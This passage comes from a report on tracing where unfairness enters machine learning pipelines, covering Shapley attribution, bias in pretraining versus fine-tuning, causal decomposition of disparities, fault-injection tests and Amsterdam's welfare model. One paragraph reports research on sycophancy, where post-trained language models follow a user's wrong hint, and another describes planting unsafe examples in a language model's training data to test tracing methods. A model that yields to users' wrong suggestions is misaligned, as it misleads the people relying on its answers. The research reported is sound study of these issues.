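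Influence also can't distinguish a labelling fault from a collection fault. If a search points to a group of recorded defaulters, removing them could narrow the gap by the same amount whether their labels are wrong or the file omits similar people who repaid. The lender would still need the outside checks described earlier to choose the right repair. Pradhan and colleagues recommend combining Gopher with error detection or information on where the data came from.

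### Following records through preprocessing

Gopher examines the training table, but the mistake may be in an earlier file. Suppose an engineer adds each applicant's local average income from a separate table. One wrong figure in that table will affect every applicant from the area. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2024) presents Datascope, a tool that assigns importance to the original records.

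The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result, can measure how much each training record contributes to a model's accuracy or fairness. A record's Shapley value is the average change in that measure when the record is added to a subset of the others, averaged first over all subsets of each size and then across the sizes. This can reveal the effect of duplicate records that appear harmless when removed one at a time. If either of two identical records is enough to create a 4-point gap, removing just one changes nothing, but each has a Shapley value of 2 points.

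A thousand records have more subsets than any computer could test, so Datascope takes several shortcuts. It tracks which original records each finished row came from, so it doesn't have to rerun the preprocessing for each subset. Some steps, such as rescaling a feature, depend on the whole dataset, so Datascope calculates the scale once and keeps it fixed. It also replaces the real model with a nearest-neighbour model, whose simple structure allows a direct calculation without retraining.

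In most tests, Karlaš and colleagues corrupted half the labels in a dataset, then repaired them in the order each method recommended. When the aim was accuracy, the shortcuts worked well. On US income data, Datascope took about 1.5 seconds to produce a ranking roughly as useful as the one a slower method produced in 10 minutes.

Fairness was harder to improve, and some methods failed to reduce the difference in error rates between men and women even when the researchers set them to optimise for it. The most successful version recalculated the rankings after each of 100 rounds of repairs, which probably helped because each repair changes which records matter most. Repairing labels to improve accuracy did not always improve fairness. The test was easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the researchers knew that the labels were at fault and had the correct ones.

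### Separating pretraining from fine-tuning

With large language models, researchers can compare whole phases of training. A developer first *pretrains* a model on a vast collection of text to produce a *base model*, then *fine-tunes* it on a smaller set of example instructions and answers, and often trains it further on people's preferences. These later steps are called *post-training*. Comparing the base model with the finished one shows what changed during post-training, but not whether the fine-tuning data contained the bias or brought out something already in the base model.

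In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) addressed this by fine-tuning two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's. They used three random seeds for each combination, then measured 32 cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. The set included stereotyping, but most of these biases do not concern demographic groups.

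Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, which suggests that the fine-tuning data did not determine the biases. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how clearly items fall into groups, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so even pretraining leaves a lot of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation came from the random seed alone, with certain biases near zero in one run and much higher in another.

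The results for *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable, suggest that pretraining and fine-tuning interact. Fine-tuning brought out the bias, but its direction depended mainly on the base model. For valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After fine-tuning on their usual datasets, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones.

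To save computing power, the researchers used a lighter form of fine-tuning and only 350,000 of the 15 million examples in one dataset. These choices may have changed the base models less than fine-tuning usually does, which would favour the researchers' conclusion. However, they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the effect of "pretraining" can't be attributed to the pretraining text alone.

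Other biases seem to arise later, in post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied cases in which a hint in the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, changes the model's answer. Base models almost never followed such hints. Post-training made the corresponding internal signal three to five times as strong, though the researchers acknowledge that this might partly be because the models became more sensitive to instructions in general.

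Research on demographic bias is mixed. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Thaler et al., 2026) traced associations between gender and occupation from a pretraining dataset into OLMo-7B. The base model amplified the associations in the data. Instruction tuning made the representation of men and women somewhat more equal but preserved the stereotypes about who does which job. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise in models' responses to prompts that mentioned different demographic groups. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores but left the groups in much the same order, with a few exceptions.

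In hiring, post-training may contribute more to bias. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews a study in which instruction-tuned models favoured female and Black applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities. The effects were much weaker in base models. The paper also warns that findings depend on how researchers signal a person's group. In another study it cites, models showed little prejudice when the prompt stated someone's race but substantial bias when the person wrote in African American English, especially after training on human feedback.

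*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports the most detailed hiring experiment, which tested the base and post-trained versions of ten open models from different developers. Each prompt described a job and two applicants, and the model chose one to interview. The researchers varied one applicant's name to suggest race and gender, and the graduation date to suggest an age of either 22–35 or 45–58. They ran 121,600 trials per model.

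Post-training lowered the selection rate for older applicants, relative to younger ones, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The relative rate fell in eight of the ten models. In Granite 4, for example, the age gap went from zero to 10 points against older applicants. The average shifts for race and gender were smaller and less consistent, at 1.1 to 1.5 points in favour of Black and female applicants. Excluding two models that had started with a strong bias against Black applicants, the average shift for race was close to zero.

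The researchers also examined versions of the Olmo model saved at different points in post-training. Most of the age bias appeared during *supervised fine-tuning*, the step in which a model learns from example answers. This result comes from only one family of models, but research on the values models express has also found the largest changes at this step.

It is less clear that fine-tuning data taught the models to prefer younger people. The same step produced the largest improvement in choosing applicants by their qualifications. Across the ten models, measures of how well applicants matched the job explained 9.3% of the variation in choices before post-training and 16.5% after. A model that chooses almost at random can't show much bias, so post-training may have allowed an existing preference to affect decisions. The older applicants also had the same qualifications as the younger ones,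 without the extra experience one might expect, and a model that has become better at reading applications might count that against them.

Bone and colleagues compared versions of each model but did not swap fine-tuning data between models, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Running their hiring test on swapped models like those of Itzhak and colleagues would help do so. If models fine-tuned on the same data showed similar age gaps despite having different base models, the data would be the more likely source. If the gap depended on the base model instead, the preference probably came from pretraining.

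## Can responsibility be divided among several stages?

An auditor can divide a disparity among several sources, but often in more than one way. When two faults interact, each fault's share of the gap depends on which one an engineer repairs first. Researchers have conventions for assigning these shares, and causal methods that divide a disparity differently, but all of them require choices that data alone can't settle.

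### Two faults that overlap

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups and approves 60 from group A but 40 from group B. It would approve 60 from each if not for two faults from the earlier loan examples. One branch logs payments late, so the labels make its customers look like defaulters, and the form has no space for a second job, so some incomes look too low. Either fault is enough to cause a refusal. Of the 20 people in group B whom the lender wrongly refuses, 6 are affected only by the late logging, 8 only by the understated income, and 6 by both.

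| Repair | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 20 points |
| Correct the labels only | 14 points |
| Correct the features only | 12 points |
| Correct both | 0 points |

If the engineer repairs the labels first, the labels account for 6 points and the features for 14. If the engineer repairs the features first, they account for 8 points and the labels for 12. The six people with both problems get their loans only after the second repair, so whichever repair comes second gets the credit for them.

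Faults can also interact the opposite way, as compression and unbalanced data did in the earlier example. Either repair alone then removes most of the gap, so whichever repair is made first gets the credit.

Banks face the same difficulty when they explain why a forecast has changed since the last run. They often replace the old inputs with the new ones one at a time. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that the shares assigned to the inputs always add up to the total change, but can differ materially depending on the order of replacement.

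### What an average over the orders means

The Shapley value, which Datascope uses to divide a model's accuracy or fairness among training records, can also divide a gap among stages. It averages each stage's contribution over every order in which the stages could be repaired. The labels' share is (6 + 12)/2 = 9 points, and the features' share is (8 + 14)/2 = 11.

For *k* stages, let *v*(*S*) be the reduction in the gap when the engineer repairs the set of stages *S*. Stage *i* then gets

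φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*k* − |*S*| − 1)! / *k*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out stage *i*, and |*S*| is the number of stages in the set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the stages in *S* come before *i*. With ten stages there are 3.6 million orders but only 1,024 combinations of repairs, each of which may require retraining the model.

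No repair in the example removes 9 points. That figure is the 6 points that correcting the labels removes by itself, plus half of the 6 points that need both repairs. A lender that can make only one repair should compare the 6 points from correcting the labels with the 8 from correcting the incomes. A lender that has already corrected the incomes should expect correcting the labels to remove 12 more points.

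The equal split is a convention. According to *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), the Shapley value is the only allocation that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, a stage that never changes anything gets zero, stages with identical effects get identical shares, and the shares for a sum of two measures are the sums of the separate shares. This is a mathematical result, but someone has to decide whether the conditions suit the problem. *Rethinking Data Value*, which is about pricing data, argues that they can be a poor fit for a pipeline. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so the average may include combinations that never arise in practice. The paper proposes an asymmetric version that accounts for the pipeline's structure.

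The shares also depend on how finely the auditor divides the pipeline. Suppose that fixing the incomes requires changing both the form and the database that stores its answers, and that neither change has any effect alone. If the auditor counts the form and the database as separate stages, each gets a Shapley value of 6 points, and the labels' share falls from 9 to 8 even though the lender's faults are the same.

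*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) applies the idea to individual features, using a method economists developed to break down income inequality. It calculates each feature's contribution for each group and takes the difference between the groups as that feature's contribution to the disparity. A feature can contribute a lot without being faulty, because it may accurately record a real difference between the groups.

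### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A disparity can also be divided by the causal paths that connect group membership to a decision. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of effect. A *direct* effect runs straight from group membership to the decision. An *indirect* effect passes through something that group membership influences, such as income. A *spurious* effect comes from a background factor that affects the decision and is linked to group membership but not caused by it. The name is a little misleading, because the resulting disparity is real.

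Let *Y* be the decision and *W* the income. Write *Y*(A, *W*(B)) for the decision a person would get if the lender treated them as a member of group A but their income was what it would be in group B. *Y*(A) means that both are as they would be in group A. For members of group B, define

- DE = P[*Y*(A, *W*(B)) | B] − P[*Y* | B], the gain if only the direct treatment changed;
- IE = P[*Y*(A, *W*(B)) | B] − P[*Y*(A) | B], the effect of having group B's incomes;
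- SE = P[*Y*(A) | B] − P[*Y* | A], the difference that remains because of background factors.

Here P is the probability of approval, and the group after the bar is the one the person really belongs to. Adding these up with the right signs cancels everything but the observed gap:

P[*Y* | B] − P[*Y* | A] = SE + IE − DE.

Zhang and Bareinboim call this the causal explanation formula. The direct effect has a minus sign because it measures what group B would gain if the direct discrimination stopped.

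The invented figures below show how it works when no background factors differ between the groups.

| Group | Approved with high income | Approved with low income | Have high income | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 60% | 66% |
| B | 70% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

If the lender applied group A's approval rates to group B's incomes, it would approve 54% of group B. The rise from 40% to 54% is a direct effect of 14 points, and the remaining 12 points of the gap are indirect. But the auditor could instead apply group B's approval rates to group A's incomes, which gives 50%. The direct effect is then 16 points and the indirect effect 10. Zhang and Bareinboim give a formula for each direction. The two agree in a linear model, where effects add. They differ here because a high income raises the chance of approval more in group A than in group B, so the split still depends on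 order.

Zhang and Bareinboim suggest predicting the effect of closing a path by deleting its term from the formula. In the example, deleting the 12-point indirect term gives a predicted gap of 14 points. That is correct if group A's incomes fall to group B's level. But if group B's incomes rise to group A's level, which is presumably what a reformer wants, the gap is 16 points.

Spurious effects matter because other causal measures can miss them entirely. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's examples, a company hires only on education, and in this imagined society education makes people less religious. Every hire is a non-believer, but changing an applicant's religion would not affect the decision. The whole disparity arises because education affects both religion and hiring. In another simulation, direct and indirect effects of about 80 percentage points each cancelled out, leaving a gap of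 less than 1 point.

### What the causal formula assumes

The accuracy of the calculation depends on the accuracy of the causal graph. The standard version assumes that no unrecorded factor affects more than one of group membership, income and the decision. Suppose a factory closes, which lowers incomes in one town and makes the lender wary of its residents. Comparing people with the same recorded income would then mix up the effect of income with the effect of the town.

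When the assumptions fail, the data may still limit the answer to a range, such as a direct effect of between 5 and 20 points. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies this to direct, indirect and spurious effects. But a wide range may be of little use to a lender deciding what to fix, and someone still has to defend the remaining assumptions. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a blog post, recounts the researcher Lipton's criticism that causal methods in machine learning inevitably need assumptions that nobody can really back up. This criticism is fair for a dataset with hundreds of features, but less so for a lender that knows how its records came about.

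Even a correct graph doesn't determine which effects are unfair. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) notes that one could require the direct, indirect, and spurious effects all to be zero, or require only the direct and indirect effects to be zero and tolerate the spurious one.

An effect along a path also doesn't identify the stage that caused it. "Direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through any other variable in the graph. If the late-logging branch is missing from the graph, a fault in the labels will show up as a direct effect of group membership. An indirect effect through recorded income might reflect real differences in earnings or errors caused by a bad form. An auditor who finds a large effect along some path has narrowed the search, but still has to test the labels, features and training along it.

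### Separating the threshold from the outcome

The causal approach gives a separate figure for one stage, the step that turns a model's scores into yes-or-no decisions. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) splits a disparity into a part that comes from the outcomes the model predicts and a part that comes from this step.

In their example, a company that used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51, then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5. It therefore hires every man and no women. Of this 100-point gap, 2 points come from the outcome and 98 from the threshold. The threshold has the same effect as in the earlier example, where it turned a 15-point gap in scores into a 100-point gap in approvals.

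The *margin complement* is a person's decision, written as 1 or 0, minus their score. It is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. A decision is always the score plus the margin complement, so any causal effect on decisions is the sum of the effects on the score and on the margin complement. Plecko and Bareinboim can therefore calculate how much the threshold adds along each of the direct, indirect and spurious paths. They also prove that, if their causal graph is right and the score is the best possible one, group membership affects the score along each path exactly as much as it affects the outcome.

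The theorem covers only the best possible score, and real scores can differ from that. Plecko and Bareinboim examined data from Broward County, Florida, where a commercial tool called COMPAS predicted whether people would reoffend. They found no statistically significant direct effect of race on reoffending but a significant direct effect on the tool's scores. Thresholding the scores had a further pronounced effect along all three paths.

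As with bias amplification, the part of the disparity that comes from the outcome may itself be a result of bias. In the hiring example, the 2-point gap could reflect the prejudice of the recruiters who made the earlier decisions.

Someone must also decide whether a lender or employer may enlarge a difference it is allowed to consider. Plecko and Bareinboim propose that regulators specify this for each path. For example, a court might accept that income differences affect scores but forbid a threshold that magnifies them.

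### Discrimination that arrives from earlier decisions

Economists have studied the same problem in chains of human decisions. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) define *direct discrimination* as treating people from different groups differently when the decision-maker has the same information about them. *Systemic discrimination* is the disparity that arises because direct discrimination in other decisions changed that information or the people themselves. The two add up to *total discrimination*, the difference in treatment between groups that were equally qualified at some chosen starting point.

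Bohren and colleagues tested this with fictitious job applications to car-industry firms, using names that suggested the applicant was Black or white. Among applicants with no work experience, those with white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback. Among experienced applicants, the gap was 4 points. Experience raised the callback rate by 10 points, so an employer who turns away inexperienced Black applicants also makes them less likely to get the next job. They estimated that about half of the total discrimination in the second round of hiring was systemic, and a conventional study of that round would have missed that half.

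The estimate of "half" also relies on data from outside the experiment. To work out how first-round callbacks would turn into experience, the researchers counted local job openings and surveyed hiring managers about how often a callback leads to a job. They found less systemic discrimination where openings were scarce or plentiful. That makes sense, because when jobs are scarce few people of either race get experience, and when they are plentiful most people do.

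A second experiment measured both parts directly. The researchers used a language model to write recommendation letters for identical résumés with male and female names, and the letters differed in their language. Real hiring managers then rated three sets of applications:

| Set | Name | Letter written for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Male | A man |
| B | Female | A man |
| C | Female | A woman |

The difference between A and B is direct discrimination, and the difference between B and C is systemic discrimination. Managers assigned wages 21% higher to set A than to set C, but the gap between A and B was not statistically significant, so nearly all of the disparity came from the letters. An auditor could test an automated hiring system the same way, by changing only the name and then only the letter.

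The definition of systemic discrimination has two versions, depending on which group's treatment the researcher holds fixed when comparing the groups. The two versions can give different answers for the same reason that the two causal formulas can.

The starting point matters even more. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists studying whether doctors recommend cancer screening fairly. One compares patients with identical medical files and finds slight discrimination against white patients. Another compares patients who gave a nurse identical answers and finds slight discrimination against Black patients, because nurses record white patients' family history in more serious language. A third compares patients with the same actual cancer status and finds much larger discrimination against Black patients, who are less likely to know their family history. All three can be right because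 their comparisons include different earlier decisions.

### One ledger for the whole pipeline

Few studies have tried to compare every stage of a machine learning pipeline on one scale. *Tracing Fairness Disparities Across the Machine Learning Pipeline*, a 2026 preprint, does so with a method called Bias Provenance and Propagation. The method measures the disparity after sampling, preprocessing, feature engineering, training and evaluation, and records where it grows and shrinks.

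The scale is ABROCA, which compares the model's performance for two groups at every possible threshold. Each group has a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. ABROCA is the area between the two curves, so it is zero if they coincide.

The preprint applies the method to a pipeline that identifies struggling students early, using 32,593 student records from the Open University. The apparent origin of the disparity differed by attribute. For disability, the disparity was present in the raw data and shrank once the pipeline added early assessment results and registration details. For sex and for deprivation, it appeared at feature engineering. The rankings of stages barely agreed across attributes (0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the preprint concludes that no stage is always the origin.

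These findings are tentative. Every disparity was below 0.08, the smallest effect of interest the researchers had set in advance, and they describe the results as patterns, not confirmed effects. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, adds that many of the confidence intervals include zero and that the study uses only one dataset. The weak agreement between attributes is also hard to interpret, because if most of the disparities are noise, their rankings would disagree even if one stage were the main source of all of them.

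The method must also measure disparity before there is a trained model. Raw records don't have true and false positive rates, so the researchers pass the data from each stage through one *frozen reference model*, which stays the same throughout. This prevents changes in the model from being mistaken for changes in the data, but it assumes that the reference model can use the information at every stage equally well.

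Suppose the raw data contain the number of tests each student took and the number passed, and an engineer later adds the pass rate. A model that only adds up weighted columns can't calculate a ratio, so it can't fully use the pass rate until the engineer adds it. If the pass rate predicts results better for men than for women, the disparity will seem to start at feature engineering. A more flexible model could work out the ratio from the raw columns, and the same disparity would seem to start with the data. The reviewer likewise warns that the estimates for early stages depend on the reference model.

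The ledger sensibly follows the pipeline's own order, but when two stages interact, it attributes their joint effect to the later one. It also has no separate entry for labels. If the recorded results were wrong for one group, every measurement in the ledger would rely on those wrong results.

The preprint also reports that adjusting the final decisions narrowed the gap at the chosen threshold without changing ABROCA. If the adjustment only moves the thresholds, ABROCA cannot change, because it is computed from ROC curves that already include every threshold. The result still illustrates that a pipeline can pass an audit of its decisions while its scores remain just as uneven.

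### Can race or sex be a cause?

Dividing a disparity into causal paths treats race or sex as something that has effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this is a conceptual mistake. They criticize *modularity*, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph is a separate mechanism that could change without altering the others. An analyst must make this assumption to hold income fixed while changing only a person's group.

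They compare sex with religion. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would mean something else. The relationship is *constitutive*, like that between hydrogen and water. An analyst who draws Catholicism as a cause of those practices and beliefs, and then tries to isolate its direct effect on some outcome, mistakes this relationship for a causal one.

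Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same is true of sex. In the Berkeley admissions case, analysts draw one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. But the association of mathematics with men is part of both what sex means socially and why sex discrimination is wrong. On this view, comparing men and women within a department doesn't isolate "sex itself", because no such thing remains once those associations are removed.

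One reply is that an intervention only has to be defined within the model, not possible in practice. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this argument in answer to earlier critics of modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that the difficulty isn't a practical one. Removing a hydrogen atom from water leaves a different substance with different properties, and a society in which sex had no connection with careers might differ just as much. We could not use calculations based on the old category to predict how the new one behaves.

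A more modest reply is that we can change something narrower than race or sex. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that intervening on a proxy is easier to make sense of than intervening on the protected characteristic. Bohren and colleagues changed only the names on job applications, and an auditor can change the group column in a file. Both are real changes with measurable effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such experiments are possible but think people usually misinterpret them. A name conveys everything an employer associates with a group, so the experiment doesn't isolate race from its social meaning.

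The objection most weakens claims such as "12 of the 26 points pass from race through income," and it weakens repair experiments much less. When the lender corrects the late-payment labels and the incomes, it changes its own records without changing anyone's race, and the gap closes whether or not race is a cause. An auditor who wants to know which stage to repair can therefore leave much of this dispute unresolved.

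### Causing a disparity and being to blame for it

A stage's share of a disparity doesn't measure how much anyone is to blame. In the opening example, the labels account for 9 points and the features for 11. Suppose the branch logged payments late because of a software failure that its staff could not have noticed, while the team behind the form had ignored complaints about second jobs for years. The shares would stay the same, but the form team would deserve most of the blame.

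Blame also doesn't have to add up to 100%. Six people in the example were refused because of both faults. The branch could argue that their recorded incomes would have led to refusal anyway, and the form team could argue the same about their labels. If both excuses worked, nobody would be responsible for six wrongful refusals. It is more reasonable to hold each team fully responsible for its own mistake. The Shapley value can't represent this because it has to divide the six refusals between the teams.

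An organisation that passes on a disparity isn't excused because the disparity began elsewhere. An earlier version of the economists' paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), discusses *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for internal transfers. The rule treated Black and white employees with the same education alike. Discrimination in schools, which the company didn't run, had left fewer Black employees with diplomas. But the company had chosen a requirement with no bearing on whether people could do the jobs, and the Court ruled against it. A lender that buys faulty records from a credit bureau is in a similar position. The bureau caused the error, but the lender decides whether to check the records before using them to refuse people.

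## How often do tracing methods find the right source?

Nobody knows how often tracing methods are right about real systems, because people use them when they don't know the true source and so can't check the answer. Researchers can instead plant a known fault in data and see whether a method finds it. In one such test, a method identified the right source in every case, but in none when the researchers gave it the wrong columns to examine.

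### Planting a fault

In an *injection test*, a researcher plants a fault in otherwise sound data, such as wrong labels for some members of one group, and trains a model on the result. The researcher then runs the diagnostic and records whether it identifies the planted fault. Repeating this with other faults, and with none, gives a success rate. The variety matters because a method that always identified the labels as the source would get a perfect score on a test that contained only label faults.

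Researchers usually start with simulated data because real data may already contain faults, so a method that reports a fault they didn't plant might still be right. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) strongly recommend using their injection software only on synthetic data, unless the user understands the biases in a real dataset in depth.

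### A perfect score, then zero

*KAISEN*, the auditing tool for clinical risk models, includes a diagnostic meant to distinguish misleading proxies from bad labels. To test the diagnostic, its developers simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases with each of three random seeds. The models received no social attributes, such as insurance status, but some of the clinical features were correlated with those attributes.

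Each simulated dataset came in three versions. The first had no planted fault. In the second, the developers set the outcomes and then inflated the disadvantaged group's proxy features, which made the group appear to be at higher risk than it was. They call this setting "model-driven", but in this report's terms the fault is in the features. In the third, they flipped about 40% of uninsured patients' labels, compared with a normal error rate of about 4%.

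The diagnostic takes two measurements. It replaces the proxy features of patients in the disadvantaged group with values from a reference group and records how far the predicted risks move. It also measures how much further the predictions are from the recorded labels in that group than among other patients. From each figure it subtracts the same figure for the fault-free version. If both remainders are close to zero, it reports no material disparity. Otherwise it compares the two remainders and reports either a model-driven disparity or label noise. These are the figures for diabetes, before the subtraction:

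| Planted fault | Change in predicted risk when proxies are replaced | Extra disagreement with labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 0.104 |
| Inflated proxies | 0.398 | 0.112 |
| Flipped labels | 0.262 | 0.187 |

Inflating the proxies raised the first measurement by 0.116 and the second by 0.008. Flipping the labels raised the second by 0.083 and slightly lowered the first. The diagnostic was correct in all 144 cases across all the diseases and seeds.

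That score overstates how well the method would work in practice. The 48 fault-free cases appear to serve as their own controls, in which case their remainders are zero by definition and the diagnostic could not have got them wrong. The other 96 cases do test the method, but an auditor would face a harder task because a hospital has no fault-free copy of its own records to use as a control. Replacing the proxies moved the predictions by 0.282 even when there was no fault, because the groups differed in their real risk. An auditor who saw only the 0.398 could not tell whether it was high.

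The developers then broke two of the test's assumptions. First, they introduced both faults at once in 48 runs. The diagnostic can give only one answer, and it returned "model-driven" 21 times and "label noise" 27 times. Someone who read only these answers would wrongly think that about half of the datasets had good labels.

Next they planted inflated proxies but told the diagnostic to examine unrelated columns. It never reported a model-driven disparity in the 48 runs. It reported no material disparity in 36 and label noise in 12, and gave no warning that anything was wrong. The 12 label-noise reports may be the more harmful mistakes, because they would lead an engineer to repair labels that were fine. The first measurement was, on average, far below the fault-free figure. A more careful rule might have treated that as suspicious, but this diagnostic's rule looks only for increases.

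The method's success depends on whether the auditor already suspects the right features. *KAISEN* recommends choosing the proxy columns before the audit, justifying them from knowledge of the field, and publishing them with the verdict. It also recommends reading the verdict as a ranking of possible explanations.

The method's developers wrote the program that generated the simulated patients, and they describe the numerical results as properties of that program. They say that perfect recovery in the simulation does not establish that the method can discover causes in real data. In real health records, nobody knows the process that produced the data, information on patients' groups is often missing or badly coded, and label errors are hard to separate from how staff document care.

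### Other tests with planted faults

Earlier studies found the same weakness in methods that explain a model's predictions. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) planted several kinds of bug in image models. Methods that highlight the influential parts of an image could identify a model's reliance on a misleading background, but not conclusively tell mislabelled training examples from normal ones. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three types of explanation on models that relied on a planted clue. The explanations were ineffective at detecting the clue when users did not know what to look for, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Some also pointed to a planted clue that the model was not using.

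*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports a more encouraging result. The researchers planted each of the three faults in the title, at several strengths, in census data and chest X-rays. The measure for each fault rose with that fault and stayed fairly flat when they planted the others, which shows that it responds to the right fault. An auditor, however, has one dataset and one reading, with no reading from before the fault to compare it with.

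Injection tests can also check methods that trace a problem to individual training records. *DATE-LM* (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones in a language model's training data, then tested how well various methods ranked the examples by their contribution to unsafe behaviour. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.01 or less. One method, which compares the model's internal representations of different texts, scored 0.989 on the largest model. Its score fell to 0.585 when the harmless examples included refusals of toxic requests, which look like unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. The other tracing methods also did much worse. The score for Wildguard, a safety classifier that doesn't trace influence, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

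The tracing methods had partly been finding examples that resembled the problem. The test concerned toxic text, not disparities between groups, but a fairness audit could easily run into the same confusion. For example, a lender looking for wrongly recorded defaults could get a list that also included genuine defaults with similar files.

Most other frameworks for injecting bias test remedies rather than whether a method can identify the fault. "Bias on Demand", a 2023 paper reprinted in Baumann (2025), *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, presents a framework for generating synthetic data with bias. Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, simulate loan applicants from two groups and study how different mitigations change a model's use of the data. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation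 of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023) takes a similar approach with artificial brain scans, and its framework can generate scans of the same simulated person with and without the planted bias.

Akpinar and colleagues' sandbox also belongs to this group. They used it to check a theorem from *Recovering from Biased Data*. According to the theorem, if a dataset is missing some of a minority group's favourable outcomes and the groups' true rates are equal, requiring equalized odds during training can recover the best possible model. They deleted such records from simulated data and measured how often the repaired model agreed with the best one. With 30,000 training records, it agreed on 98% of people, but with 300 it agreed on only 84%.

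The repair failed badly when the true rates differed. When 50% of the minority and 80% of the majority had favourable outcomes, the repaired model agreed with the best one on only 42% of minority cases, even with 30,000 records before the deletions. The repair also did poorly when one group's labels had more errors than the other's, because equalized odds can then rule out even a perfect model. For example, if favourable and unfavourable outcomes are equally common, and 40% of the majority's labels and 10% of the minority's are wrong, a perfect model measured against those labels has a true positive rate of 60% for the majority and 90% for the minority. Equalized odds requires those rates to be equal.

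### People tracing faults by hand

A person often has to suggest the source of bias before any tool can test it, and *KAISEN*'s failure shows how much the result depends on that first guess. There is little evidence on how well people make this guess, but some comes from a classroom exercise that Black and colleagues ran. After a lecture, 37 students formed small teams, and each team chose a field such as housing or finance. The teams had 30 minutes to discuss four questions, which the students then answered individually in writing. They had to define what the model predicts, describe a harm, suggest where in the pipeline it came from, and propose a remedy.

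Some teams made mistakes before they reached the cause. The housing team named "price discrepancies" as the harm without saying who suffered from them or compared with whom. The finance team blamed developers' biases without identifying a step in the pipeline. Teams also struggled to choose a remedy. The team that had blamed a child-welfare tool's coarse racial categories proposed selecting the training records at random, which would not have changed the categories. The teams that had blamed only "biased data" proposed collecting more comprehensive data.

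This small qualitative study gives no success rate. The students invented their own cases, so there were no right answers to check their explanations against, and the researchers judged whether each explanation was plausible. The students also had only half an hour and, unlike a team working on a real system, no data to look at. A better test would give engineers a working pipeline with a planted fault and count how many found it.

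### Amsterdam's repair

An organisation with a real system can correct the suspected stage and measure the disparity again. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model using code from the city and tests the city ran on its behalf. It reported on the project with two other outlets in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

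The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants.

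The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found the opposite pattern in their mistakes.

| Who or what chose the applications | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
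|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

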